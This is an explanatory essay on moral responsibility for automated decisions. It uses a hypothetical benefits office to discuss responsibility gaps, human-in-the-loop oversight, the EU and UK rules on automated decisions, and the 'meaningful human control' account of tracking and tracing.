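# Moral responsibility for automated decisions: arrangements that keep people in control without doing all the work

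## What it means to be responsible for an automated decision

Organisations use computer systems, largely to save work, for decisions that staff once made case by case, such as who gets a loan, which applicants are interviewed and which patient sees a doctor first. The people affected still expect somebody to be responsible for the result, which can mean explaining it, correcting it or taking the blame for it. Work on moral responsibility for automated decisions is about who that person is, and how an organisation has to operate for the person it names to actually be responsible.

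A hypothetical benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year. Its officials used to read every file. Now a system compares each application with tax and housing records and proposes a grant or a refusal, and an official clicks "approve" before the letter goes out. In one case, the system counts a family's one-off back payment as monthly income and proposes a refusal. An official approves it, and the family loses money it is entitled to.

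Several people could be responsible. The official clicked, but a manager set the number of files she has to clear, a director bought the system, and a contractor's engineers wrote the income rule without a field for one-off payments. The system itself is a poor candidate. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, the philosopher Trystan Goetze recalls a 1979 IBM slide warning that a computer can't be held accountable and so should not make a management decision. Goetze adds that no existing computer has the capacities for control and knowledge that moral agency requires.

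### Control and knowledge

The official's click helped cause the refusal, but that alone does not make her morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion. If she had no reason to expect one, it is doubtful that she deserves blame. Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame or praise. The control condition is that the person acted freely and had enough influence over what happened. The knowledge condition (the "epistemic" condition in the literature) is that she understood what she was doing.

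*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), another entry in the same encyclopedia, divides the knowledge condition into awareness of the action, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. In its example, a man presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill, and the woman standing on it falls and breaks an arm. At first sight he is not to blame, because he did not know what he was doing.

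The benefits official is a harder case. She knows that she is approving a refusal and what a refusal does to a household, but she doesn't know about the misread back payment that makes this refusal wrong. Philosophers disagree about how much she must foresee to be responsible. Some hold that a person must have in mind the specific kind of harm that occurs, while others think it is enough to believe that someone might be harmed. An official who has heard only that the system "makes mistakes" fails the first test but may pass the second.

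Most philosophers also think that ignorance does not excuse people who are to blame for it. The man at the treadmill would be harder to excuse if he had thrown away the booklet that explained the equipment. The same goes for a benefits official who skipped the training, or a director who never asked how often the system wrongly refuses people. This matters for automated decisions because the harmful ignorance often dates from before the first claim, when nobody tested the income rule.

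The philosopher Michael Zimmerman objects to this way of assigning blame. He argues that the official is culpable for skipping the training only if she knew at the time that skipping it was wrong. If she didn't, we have to look for an earlier lapse and ask the same question about it. If he is right, very few people are to blame, in the benefits office or anywhere else, whether or not computers are involved. His opponents reply that a belief at the back of the mind can be enough. A babysitter who knows about a child's allergy but doesn't think of it when she serves the wrong food still seems blameworthy.

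Control is just as hard to locate, because computing spreads it over many people and long periods. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) points out, the designers of an automated decision system determine the outcomes of decisions in advance but rarely see what happens to the people affected. The engineers in the example had the most control over the income rule but will probably never hear of the family, while the official who has the file in front of her has no say over the rule.

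### Blame, answers, damages and duties

When the family's lawyer asks who is responsible, she could mean several things, and the answers need not name the same person.

She may want to know who is blameworthy, that is, who did wrong without a good excuse and so deserves censure or resentment. Or she may want someone to answer for the decision. Answerability means owing others an explanation and justification of one's conduct. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, keep it apart from blame: a person can face a legitimate demand for reasons before anyone has shown that she deserves resentment. The director could owe the family an account of why the system had no field for back payments even if every step she took was reasonable. (Other philosophers use "answerability" for something closer to blame, which causes some confusion.)

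Legal liability has its own rules. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that strict liability and tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) need only a fairly simple causal link between a person and a harm. Criminal responsibility typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A legislature could therefore make the office compensate every family it wrongly refuses, whether or not anyone was at fault. The family would get its money but still not know whether anyone had done wrong, and a court would struggle to convict an official who never had the knowledge or opportunity to act otherwise.

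Finally, responsibility can mean a forward-looking duty, as when a manager says that checking the income data is Anna's responsibility. This sense also bears on blame. Baum and colleagues take from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff the principle that responsibility after the event depends on responsibility before it. To judge Anna for a harm, one has to know what her role required her to guard against. If the office gave nobody the job of looking for wrongful refusals, nobody can be judged for failing to do it, and one has to ask instead who had the duty to create the job.

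Some forward-looking duties begin only after harm has happened. Goetze compares the makers and users of a decision system with the parents of a child who has broken something. People don't blame the parents as if they had broken it themselves, but do expect them to apologise, explain and clean up.

### The responsibility gap and its four kinds

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible although nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for learning machines, whose makers cannot fully predict their behaviour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this account was too narrow, because learning software is only one of several causes and blame is only one of the things that can be missing. They distinguish four gaps, and the benefits office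 could easily have all four at once.

- **Culpability gap.** Nobody is open to legitimate blame. The engineers tested the income rule on a reasonable sample that happened to contain no back payments, the director relied on a test report that any careful director would have accepted, and the official could not see how the system had calculated income. Each of them has an excuse, and each excuse is good.
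- **Moral accountability gap.** People cannot explain their own conduct to one another. The mother telephones to ask why the office refused her, and the official can only read out "income above threshold". She is not hiding anything. She does not understand the decision that she approved.
- **Public accountability gap.** A public body cannot explain its actions to a forum entitled to question it. A parliamentary committee asks how the office calculates income, and the office replies that the contractor treats the method as a trade secret.
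- **Active responsibility gap.** The people involved are not aware enough, able enough or motivated enough to prevent harm. The engineers think their task is to match the software to the specification, the officials assume that somebody has tested it, and no one regards wrongful refusals as their own problem.

Some real cases resemble the trade-secret reply. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

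These difficulties can arise without artificial intelligence. Political theorists have long written about the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one's share looks large enough to justify blame. The encyclopedia entry on computing describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a weak response to accident reports all played a part. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person.

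Closing one gap can leave the others open. Software that clearly explained each refusal would help the official on the telephone, but it would not change the attitude of engineers who think wrongful refusals are someone else's concern. No-fault compensation would pay the family but leave the committee's question unanswered.

The definition is disputed, and much depends on its word "seems". *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes splitting it into two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Other philosophers think that ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness already cover nearly every case. On their view, the office has a responsible person but has not looked hard enough to find them.

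### In, on and out of the loop

Regulators and engineers usually describe human control by a person's position relative to a "loop". With a human in the loop, a system's output takes effect only after a person acts on it. The benefits office works this way, since an official must click before any letter goes out. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Letters would go out automatically, and an official could stop one. With humans out of the loop, the office would switch the system on and leave it to run.

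*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person is there to prevent accidents, to debates on autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an attack, and to machine learning, where the person's responses supply training data. These different origins may be why people expect so much of it. One click by a benefits official could prevent an error, authorise a decision and supply training data, or it could do none of these.

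Kevin Baum and Johann Laux distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by causal role. As *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises their account, a person in the loop is a necessary part of the process that produces an output, while a person on the loop stands outside that process and can correct it. They conclude that only the person on the loop is in a position of oversight proper. On this account, pressing an "approve" button is not oversight proper, though some people may think of it as the stronger safeguard. The benefits office fits the account rather well, because the official there is one more step in making the decision and nobody checks that step.

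All of these labels describe a person's position in the process, but her ability to change the outcome depends on her information, time, authority and understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone can be in the loop of a weapon system and have only the task of pressing a button when a light comes on. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four further things she needs. She must be able to affect the outcome, know enough about the situation, control her own attention and conduct, and intend to do the job properly. A benefits official could be unable to affect the outcome because only a supervisor can overturn a refusal, know too little because the screen omits the income calculation, and struggle to concentrate because it is four in the afternoon and she has approved 200 claims.

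Lack of time alone can make the label "human in the loop" meaningless. Suppose ten officials share the 100,000 claims and each works 220 days a year, seven and a half hours a day. Each official handles about 45 claims a day and has ten minutes for each one. If there are only two officials, each handles about 227 claims a day and has two minutes for each. An organisation chart would show a human in the loop in both cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical reviewer (a person who checks individual outputs) at a loan company with about 300 proposals a day. In the same working day, that reviewer would have a minute and a half for each proposal.

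*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Every participant saw six possible actions, but a support system greyed out the ones it classed as unsafe, so that some participants could select any of the six and others only four, two or one. They could also reject all the actions. Participants with only one action to select chose more accurately than the rest and felt less responsible for a crash. The researchers found no difference in felt responsibility between those with two, four and six options. Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because rejecting could not save the drone, and the researchers call the option to reject a pseudo-choice. The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were, and a simulation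 with untrained participants is weak evidence about a real office. Still, an "approve" button looks a lot like the single-action condition when the only alternative is to fill in a form, accept a delay and talk to the manager.

Onlookers may blame an official who can intervene in an automated decision just as much when the system is badly designed. *In the loop, out of sync*, a conference abstract, reports two experiments. In the first, 260 people read about a hospital system that wrongly gave a patient low priority, after which the patient died. They held the nurse about equally responsible whether she was in the loop or on the loop, and much less responsible when she was out of the loop. The second, with 520 people, varied whether the system met conditions of good design. This changed how responsible people held the IT staff and the hospital board, but made no significant difference to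 how responsible they held the nurse.

### Why delegation need not end responsibility

People can also be responsible for decisions they delegate. Before the benefits office bought its system, the director delegated 100,000 files to caseworkers. In the standard picture from management theory, which Baum and colleagues trace to Peter Drucker, a manager who delegates a complex task sets goals and limits beforehand and assesses the results afterwards, without interfering in between. If a caseworker refused a family because the director's instructions did not cover back payments, the director would have to answer for the instructions, even though she had never heard of the family. She controlled the work by choosing whom to hire, giving them instructions, sampling their files and making changes when she found mistakes.

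Baum and colleagues think the comparison between a caseworker and an AI system fails in an important way. A caseworker learns the office's purposes through training and from colleagues, and her manager can ask whether she understands why a rule matters and correct her if she does not. Nobody can rely on an AI system to learn in these ways, so the office has to spell out in advance much of what it could leave unsaid to a caseworker.

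Another difference is that the caseworker is a moral agent and carries part of the responsibility herself. When software replaces her, somebody else must take over the caseworker's part, or it disappears. The director can therefore remain responsible when she delegates to a machine, but she has to take on more than she did when delegating to a person.

### Five views and four questions

People who accept most of this still disagree about what the benefits office should do. Their positions fall into five broad views.

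- A person should decide each case, because a family is owed the judgement of someone who has considered its situation.
- Control lies in designing the system to follow human reasons. Its defenders ask that the system's behaviour change when the relevant reasons or facts change, and that someone in the chain understand both the system and their own part in it.
- Institutions should be accountable, not case reviewers. The office should have to justify using the system at all, in public and with evidence.
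- Whoever sets the terms on which the system acts must answer for the results, at fault or not.
- No arrangement can fully secure responsibility, or none needs to. Matthias and Robert Sparrow, who writes on autonomous weapons, hold that some machines leave nobody whom it would be fair to blame; others reply that societies already live with harms of that sort.

These views differ on four questions. Can reviewers catch the system's mistakes? If they mostly cannot, the first view is hard to defend. How much case-by-case work can people give up before their control is only nominal? Whose values and interests should the system follow when the director, the taxpayer and the claimant want different things? And does naming a responsible person protect the public, or only provide someone to blame?

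## The view that a person should decide each case

On this view, a benefits office may use a computer to fetch tax records and add up income, but an official must decide whether each family gets the money. Crootof, Kaminski and Price's *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law review article, collects most of the arguments for this view, though the three professors do not take a side.

### What a person can do for the family

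People write rules for common cases, and an official can notice an uncommon one. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The assumption fails if the patient is a Jehovah's Witness, and a doctor who knows this can adjust the estimate. Similarly, an official who reads the family's bank statement can see that the money was a back payment, even if nobody foresaw the problem. The engineers could add a field for back payments, but only after somebody has noticed the mistake, and the next odd case will probably involve something else.

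Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen when no person decides a case. Its MIDAS system accused people of fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud. This supports the view only weakly, because the two groups of cases may have differed to begin with, and reviewers who let through that many false accusations provide little protection.

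Defenders also appeal to respect. A refusal can leave a family unable to pay its rent, and some legal scholars think that leaving such a decision to software reduces a person to her records. Crootof and colleagues separate two versions of this argument. In the strong version, a decision is more humane simply because a human took part. In the weaker version, the person matters because of what she does, such as considering the family's circumstances or letting them contest the result. The weaker version is easier to defend, because an official who clicks "approve" without opening the file hardly seems to show the family respect. But the weaker version also allows an office to show respect in other ways, such as through a good appeals process.

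The family also needs someone to appeal to. It can ask an official why she refused, tell her the money was arrears, and perhaps change her mind. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that people want humans in decisions because they want to argue with the decision-maker and hear a justification they can accept. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although where the data came from mattered much more. They also warn that a person can make a decision look legitimate while giving reasons that played no part in it.

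Finally, an official is responsible for a decision she has really made. She understood the case and could have decided otherwise, so she meets the knowledge and control conditions for responsibility, and there is no responsibility gap. Crootof and colleagues say that a person in the loop might legitimately be held responsible if she has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. This may be the view's biggest attraction, since defenders of the other views have to look for the responsible person further from the decision.

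### Asaro and the use of force

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, applies the view to war. He demands that a person decide on each use of force shortly before it happens. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), he argues from human rights that a killing is legitimate only if a person has judged that particular killing to be justified, much as a court has to reach a judgement before it punishes. He thinks nobody may delegate this judgement to an automated process.

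The timing of the decision matters because circumstances change. An officer who approves a target on Monday can't know that a bus will stop beside it on Thursday, and the weapon's designers know even less. But deciding shortly before each attack isn't enough, since a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on does that too. Asaro must therefore be demanding a considered decision, which takes time that a soldier may not have. The argument from respect also has limits in war. Crootof and colleagues point out that an incoming missile isn't owed a human decision about whether to shoot it down.

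### How European and British law express the view

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never invokes it. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR therefore requires less than the view that a person should decide each case, because a parliament could authorise the benefits office to refuse claims automatically.

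The EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions say that an organization cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person approve decisions as a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice decided the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, and a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving such a score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the agency would not owe the applicant an explanation and the lender would not have one to give. The ruling is about credit scores, but the reasoning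 seems to fit the benefits office. If officials almost always follow the system's proposal, a court might treat the proposal as the decision.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14(4), as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

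- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. An official should know that the income rule has no field for one-off payments.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice when other available information shows it is wrong. The office could put a warning on the screen, though being aware of the tendency may not cure it.
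- (c) Interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available. "Income above threshold" is hard to interpret without a breakdown of the income.
- (d) Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The official could grant the family's claim against the system's proposal.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. The office would need this once officials found the same error in several files.

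Item (d) comes closest to the view, but it requires only that the official be able to override the system. The office could satisfy all five items with a person on the loop who never looks at most claims. Article 14(5) is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration and border control.

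As of December 2026, these high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems like the benefits office's. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A public body that starts using its system before December 2027, and does not significantly change the design afterwards, has until 2 August 2030 to comply.

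The UK has moved further from the view. Its *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 in British law. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. An organisation may usually make solely automated decisions if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records involved in many disability claims. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator,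 describing a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

The Act does not define "meaningful", though it allows ministers to specify cases that do or do not qualify. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance that the regulator opened for consultation in March, sets out five criteria. The reviewer should assess the decision when she can affect it, be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, have enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations, and take into account the data behind the decision. She should do this for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases unchecked, and designing the system does not count, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. The draft comes close to turning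 the view into a legal test, but an office that fails the test need only provide the safeguards and respect the restrictions on sensitive data.

The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so it is doubtful how well they meet the standard. The 2025 Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision, so an "approve" screen that nobody reads would seem to be enough.

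### Nine roles for a person in the loop

These laws all call for a person, but for different reasons, which they often leave unstated. Crootof and colleagues think this is a common mistake. They call one form of it the "MABA-MABA trap", after the engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislator sees something that software does badly, adds a human who does it well, and forgets that combining the two creates new problems. The article distinguishes nine roles that a lawmaker might have in mind for the person, and one official can fill several.

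| Role | What the person is there to do | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Correct errors and bias, and adapt results to unusual circumstances | Notices that the back payment was a one-off |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Halts the letters after a faulty update |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Explains the income calculation to the mother |
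| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | Hears the family before refusing it |
| Accountability | Carry liability or blame | Signs the refusal |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | Appears in the annual report as a safeguard |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Limits how many refusals go out in a day |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | Keeps her post after the office automates |
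| Interface | Help people use the system | Enters answers for a claimant who can't use the website |

Crootof and colleagues argue that a law must make clear which role the human is meant to fill, because different roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons must know how the system reached the result, but need not be able to change it. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs no power. If the law requires only "a human", an organisation can hire the cheapest kind, and an inspector has no standard for judging whether that person is failing.

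Vagueness also makes it easy to hide motives. A profession that wants to protect its jobs will usually say that its members catch errors, which is sometimes true. But if the aim is accuracy, better software might achieve it more cheaply, and nobody will discuss that option while the wish to protect jobs stays hidden.

The article criticises the 2021 draft of the AI Act for mixing different roles of human oversight. The draft's oversight rule aimed to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it used the methods of product safety regulation for all three. Protecting health and safety mostly means correcting errors, but protecting rights can be a matter of dignity. The final Act kept the same three aims.

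People who want a human decision in each case need the official to correct errors, give reasons, respect the family and carry responsibility, and an official who only clicks through cases can't do all of that.

### What separates deciding from approving

An official decides a claim if the outcome depends on her own judgement of it. When she refuses a claim, for example, she has decided it if she would have granted it had the evidence supported it, whatever the system proposed. If the same letter would have gone out regardless of the evidence, she has only approved the system's proposal. Her judgement can fail to affect the outcome in several ways, and each points to something she needs in order to decide.

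1. Independent information. If she sees only the system's proposal and the system's own summary, she has no way to discover that the summary is wrong. She needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the bank statement or a call to the claimant.
2. Time. The bank statement is useless to her if the next claim arrives before she can read it.
3. Competence. She has to know the benefit rules well enough to reach her own answer, and the system well enough to know where it tends to go wrong.
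4. Authority to refuse the proposal. If she concludes that the system is wrong and can only pass a note to a supervisor, the supervisor is the one who decides.
5. No penalty for refusing it. An official with everything else on the list may still click "approve" if each disagreement lowers her performance score. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, an opinion piece, complains that the AI Act requires a person who can override the system while the systems penalise exactly that person.

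The first four conditions are close to the "power, information, judgment, and time" that Crootof and colleagues mention. The penalty should be listed separately because an office can give officials full authority on paper but still discourage them from using it.

The legal tests cover only part of the list. The ICO's five criteria and the five items of Article 14(4) both deal with competence and authority, but neither specifies how long a case should take or protects an official who often disagrees with the system. The ICO's information criterion refers to the data on which the decision was based, so an official could arguably meet it by rereading the same wrong income figure.

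The official who refused the family probably lacked most of these things. Suppose she is one of only two officials, with about two minutes for each claim, a screen that omits the income calculation and no power to overturn a refusal herself. She may well be competent, because she spent years reading whole files, but her successor will have only approved proposals. The office also counts the claims each official clears in a day, so a ten-minute call to the mother looks like slow work. Under these conditions, even a conscientious official will approve most of the proposals she sees.

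To make the reviewer the decision-maker, the office would have to show her the documents, give her time to read them, keep her in practice at judging cases, and let her overturn the system's proposals without anyone else's approval. It would also have to stop counting overturned proposals against her. Even then, she might defer to the system out of habit, a possibility that experiments on reviewers could test.

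### The cost of deciding every case

The obvious objection is that this is expensive. If reading a file properly takes half an hour, the office's 100,000 claims need 50,000 hours a year. At 1,650 working hours a year per official, the office needs about 30 officials, instead of the two who could click through the same claims. Clyde argues more generally that if an organisation had enough workers to review decisions so carefully that they could justify them as their own, it would not need the automation, because the workers could make the decisions themselves.

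Having a person decide each case has drawbacks besides the wages. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) lists faster and more consistent decisions among the benefits of automation. A family with no income is worse off if it waits six weeks for a careful official than if software pays it today. Thirty officials will also judge similar claims differently, and Clyde doubts that the rightness of a decision should depend on which reviewer a person gets. Crootof and colleagues accept that an office that adjusts every result to individual circumstances loses some of the fairness of treating like cases alike.

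Defenders of the view can accept all of this and still argue that some decisions should stay slow. Crootof and colleagues note that many harms come from the speed of automated systems, and that a regulator could slow high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade. At the benefits office, software with a bad income rule could refuse thousands of families in an afternoon, while thirty officials would take weeks to work through the same claims, and one of them might notice the pattern. France bans automated decisions in its courts, and Crootof and colleagues suggest that a judge might remain central to sentencing even if software predicted reoffending more accurately, because a judge can offer reasons and respect.

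Defenders can add that officials need not do everything by hand to decide each case. If software collected the records and checked the sums, cutting the time for each file from 30 minutes to 20, the office would need about 20 officials. That would be a real saving, though far smaller than the director probably expected when she bought the system.

The reply is strongest for decisions that are severe and hard to reverse, such as a prison sentence or an attack. It is weaker for an ordinary benefit payment, where delay harms the claimant and the office can often correct a mistake the following month. As a compromise, officials could decide only the claims that the system proposes to refuse. If that were one claim in five, they would have 20,000 files to read, which is work for about six people. But the system would then determine which claims an official sees, and a family it wrongly paid might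 have to repay the money a year later.

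## The view that control lies in designing the system to follow human reasons

On this view, control lies in how people and software work together, so the benefits office may be able to avoid the expense of employing thirty officials.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out the best-known version of this view. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from debates about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners supported the idea but nobody had a detailed theory of it. In their account, people have meaningful human control over a system when they have the kind of control that makes it fair to hold them morally responsible for what it does. Most of their examples are military, but they intend the account to also cover self-driving cars and machine learning.

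### From a person's control to a system's

The account borrows from a 1998 theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about what control a person must have over her own action to be responsible for it. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, which means they think people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary causes, like everything else in nature. They call the required control "guidance control", and it has two conditions.

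One is that the process leading to the action, which they call the mechanism, responds to reasons. The person must be able to recognise strong reasons for or against acting, and to act on them in a wide enough range of circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic who stays indoors when she could safely rescue someone in the street. She knows she ought to help, but her phobia makes it extremely difficult, so she has an excuse.

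The other condition is that the mechanism is her own. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may react morally to her because of this, and she must have evidence for both beliefs. A brainwashed person fails this condition because, although her conduct may respond very well to reasons, the reasons are somebody else's. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets it, because she chose a random method and can't blame the coin for the result.

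Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat an automated system as part of the mechanism through which people act. They appeal to philosophers who argue that human thinking extends beyond the brain into the tools people use. At the benefits office, the mechanism would include the engineers' income rule, the computer that applies it, the screen and the official's click. They call their versions of the conditions about responding to reasons and ownership "tracking" and "tracing", respectively.

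The step is easier for tracking than for tracing. It makes sense to ask whether an office responds to reasons, since anyone can look at what it does. But a contractor, a computer and ten officials have no single mind that could take responsibility for the mechanism, so tracing requires finding a person who can.

### Tracking

A system tracks something if its behaviour would change when that thing changed, as the mercury in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to define knowledge. On his definition, a person knows something if:

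1. It is true.
2. She believes it.
3. If it were false, she would not believe it.
4. If it were true, she would believe it, even if other circumstances were a little different.

Suppose a woman is watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the BBC switches to last year's final between the same two players. She comes back, sees Federer serving at match point, turns off the television and concludes that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes and he wins. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she doesn't know that he won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost, which fails the third condition.

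The same test applies to instruments. A military system designed to detect children near a target tracks their presence if it would report children when they were there, and only then. One correct report doesn't show this, just as the viewer's correct belief didn't show that she knew. Somebody has to find out what the system would do in other circumstances.

The wolf and husky classifier, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from Ribeiro and colleagues, shows how a system can give right answers without tracking. The software learned to sort photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and made no mistakes on new pictures. But most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't, and the software had learned to respond to the snow. To track wolves, it must meet three conditions. It must label the wolf in front of it "wolf". It must not label a husky "wolf" in any of a wide variety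 of settings, but it would mislabel a husky in snow. It must also recognise wolves in the same variety of settings, but it would probably miss a wolf on grass. Testing it on more photographs of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons as well as track the facts. A weapon that recognised children perfectly and fired anyway would track the facts without responding to the commander's reason for wanting to know whether children were present. The system should stop when the facts give those people a reason to stop, and its behaviour should change if their reasons change.

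No system follows human reasons perfectly, and the account allows for systems that work with probabilities. Somebody has to decide how reliable a system must be for a given purpose. A robot that cares for patients should respond to signs of distress more readily than one that serves customers in a shop. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) adds the complication that reasons do not always settle a choice.

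The view also leaves open whose reasons count, as long as they are human. A self-driving car has to obey traffic laws even if its passenger wants to ignore them. When it does, it tracks the reasons of legislators rather than the passenger's, and it can still be under meaningful human control.

### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to control her car at the moment of the crash, but we still blame her because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. Philosophers say that her responsibility traces back to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility for the crash would trace back to him.

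Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend tracing to cases with many people and machines. Modern airliners have collision avoidance systems that can swerve the plane in a split second. Pilots normally defer to them but can override them. If the system prevents a pilot from avoiding a collision, he may have no control at that point, but he had a duty to check beforehand, or have someone check for him, whether the system would allow him to do what he ought to do. If he skipped the check, his responsibility traces back to that failure. If he did everything he could and an engineer or inspector failed in their duty, responsibility may trace back to them. Designers also have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy.

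This leads to the tracing condition. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must:

- (a) understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and
- (b) understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to her morally because of what the system does and the role she has.

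The same person has to meet both parts, so a gap can open when programmers have the technical understanding and commanders have the sense of responsibility. Tracing is also meant to help prevent failures, because someone who knows how a system fails, and knows that people will hold her responsible, has the means and a motive to prevent them.

### Presence, distance and bad ends

Tracking and tracing explain why having a person in the loop is often not enough. She may influence one part of the process when another part matters more, so her presence doesn't affect whether the system tracks the relevant reasons. Or she may not understand the system, so she can't be the person that tracing requires.

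The person in control does not have to be close to the action either. Peter Asaro demands a human decision shortly before each attack, but another writer on autonomous weapons, Roorda, thinks that commanders can keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures when they decide to deploy a weapon. In Roorda's view, commanders who follow the procedures will send the weapon only into situations where it behaves as they intend, and if they send it elsewhere, they are clearly responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can keep control from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because requiring a general to weigh everything relevant does not make her able to do so. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what she would have to consider before deploying such a weapon, including whether it can comply with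 humanitarian law in that place, whether her staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with it and how well its operators are trained.

They also agree with Asaro about the weapons available when they wrote. On a changing battlefield, those weapons could not distinguish civilians who had apparently joined the fighting from other civilians. They therefore failed the tracking condition, and letting them start attacks unsupervised would put them outside meaningful human control. Better sensors might resolve this objection, but they would not resolve Asaro's.

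Meaningful human control does not guarantee that a system does good. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the weapon is under her control, since it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and she understands what she is doing. There is no responsibility gap because she is guilty. A benefits director who bought software to refuse people unlawfully would be in the same position.

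### Designing the system, its surroundings and people's duties

Since control depends on the whole arrangement, designers can improve it by changing the system itself, for example by making a car better at recognising cyclists, or by changing its environment. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it drives in a separate lane away from them. Changing the environment is often easier than making the system more capable.

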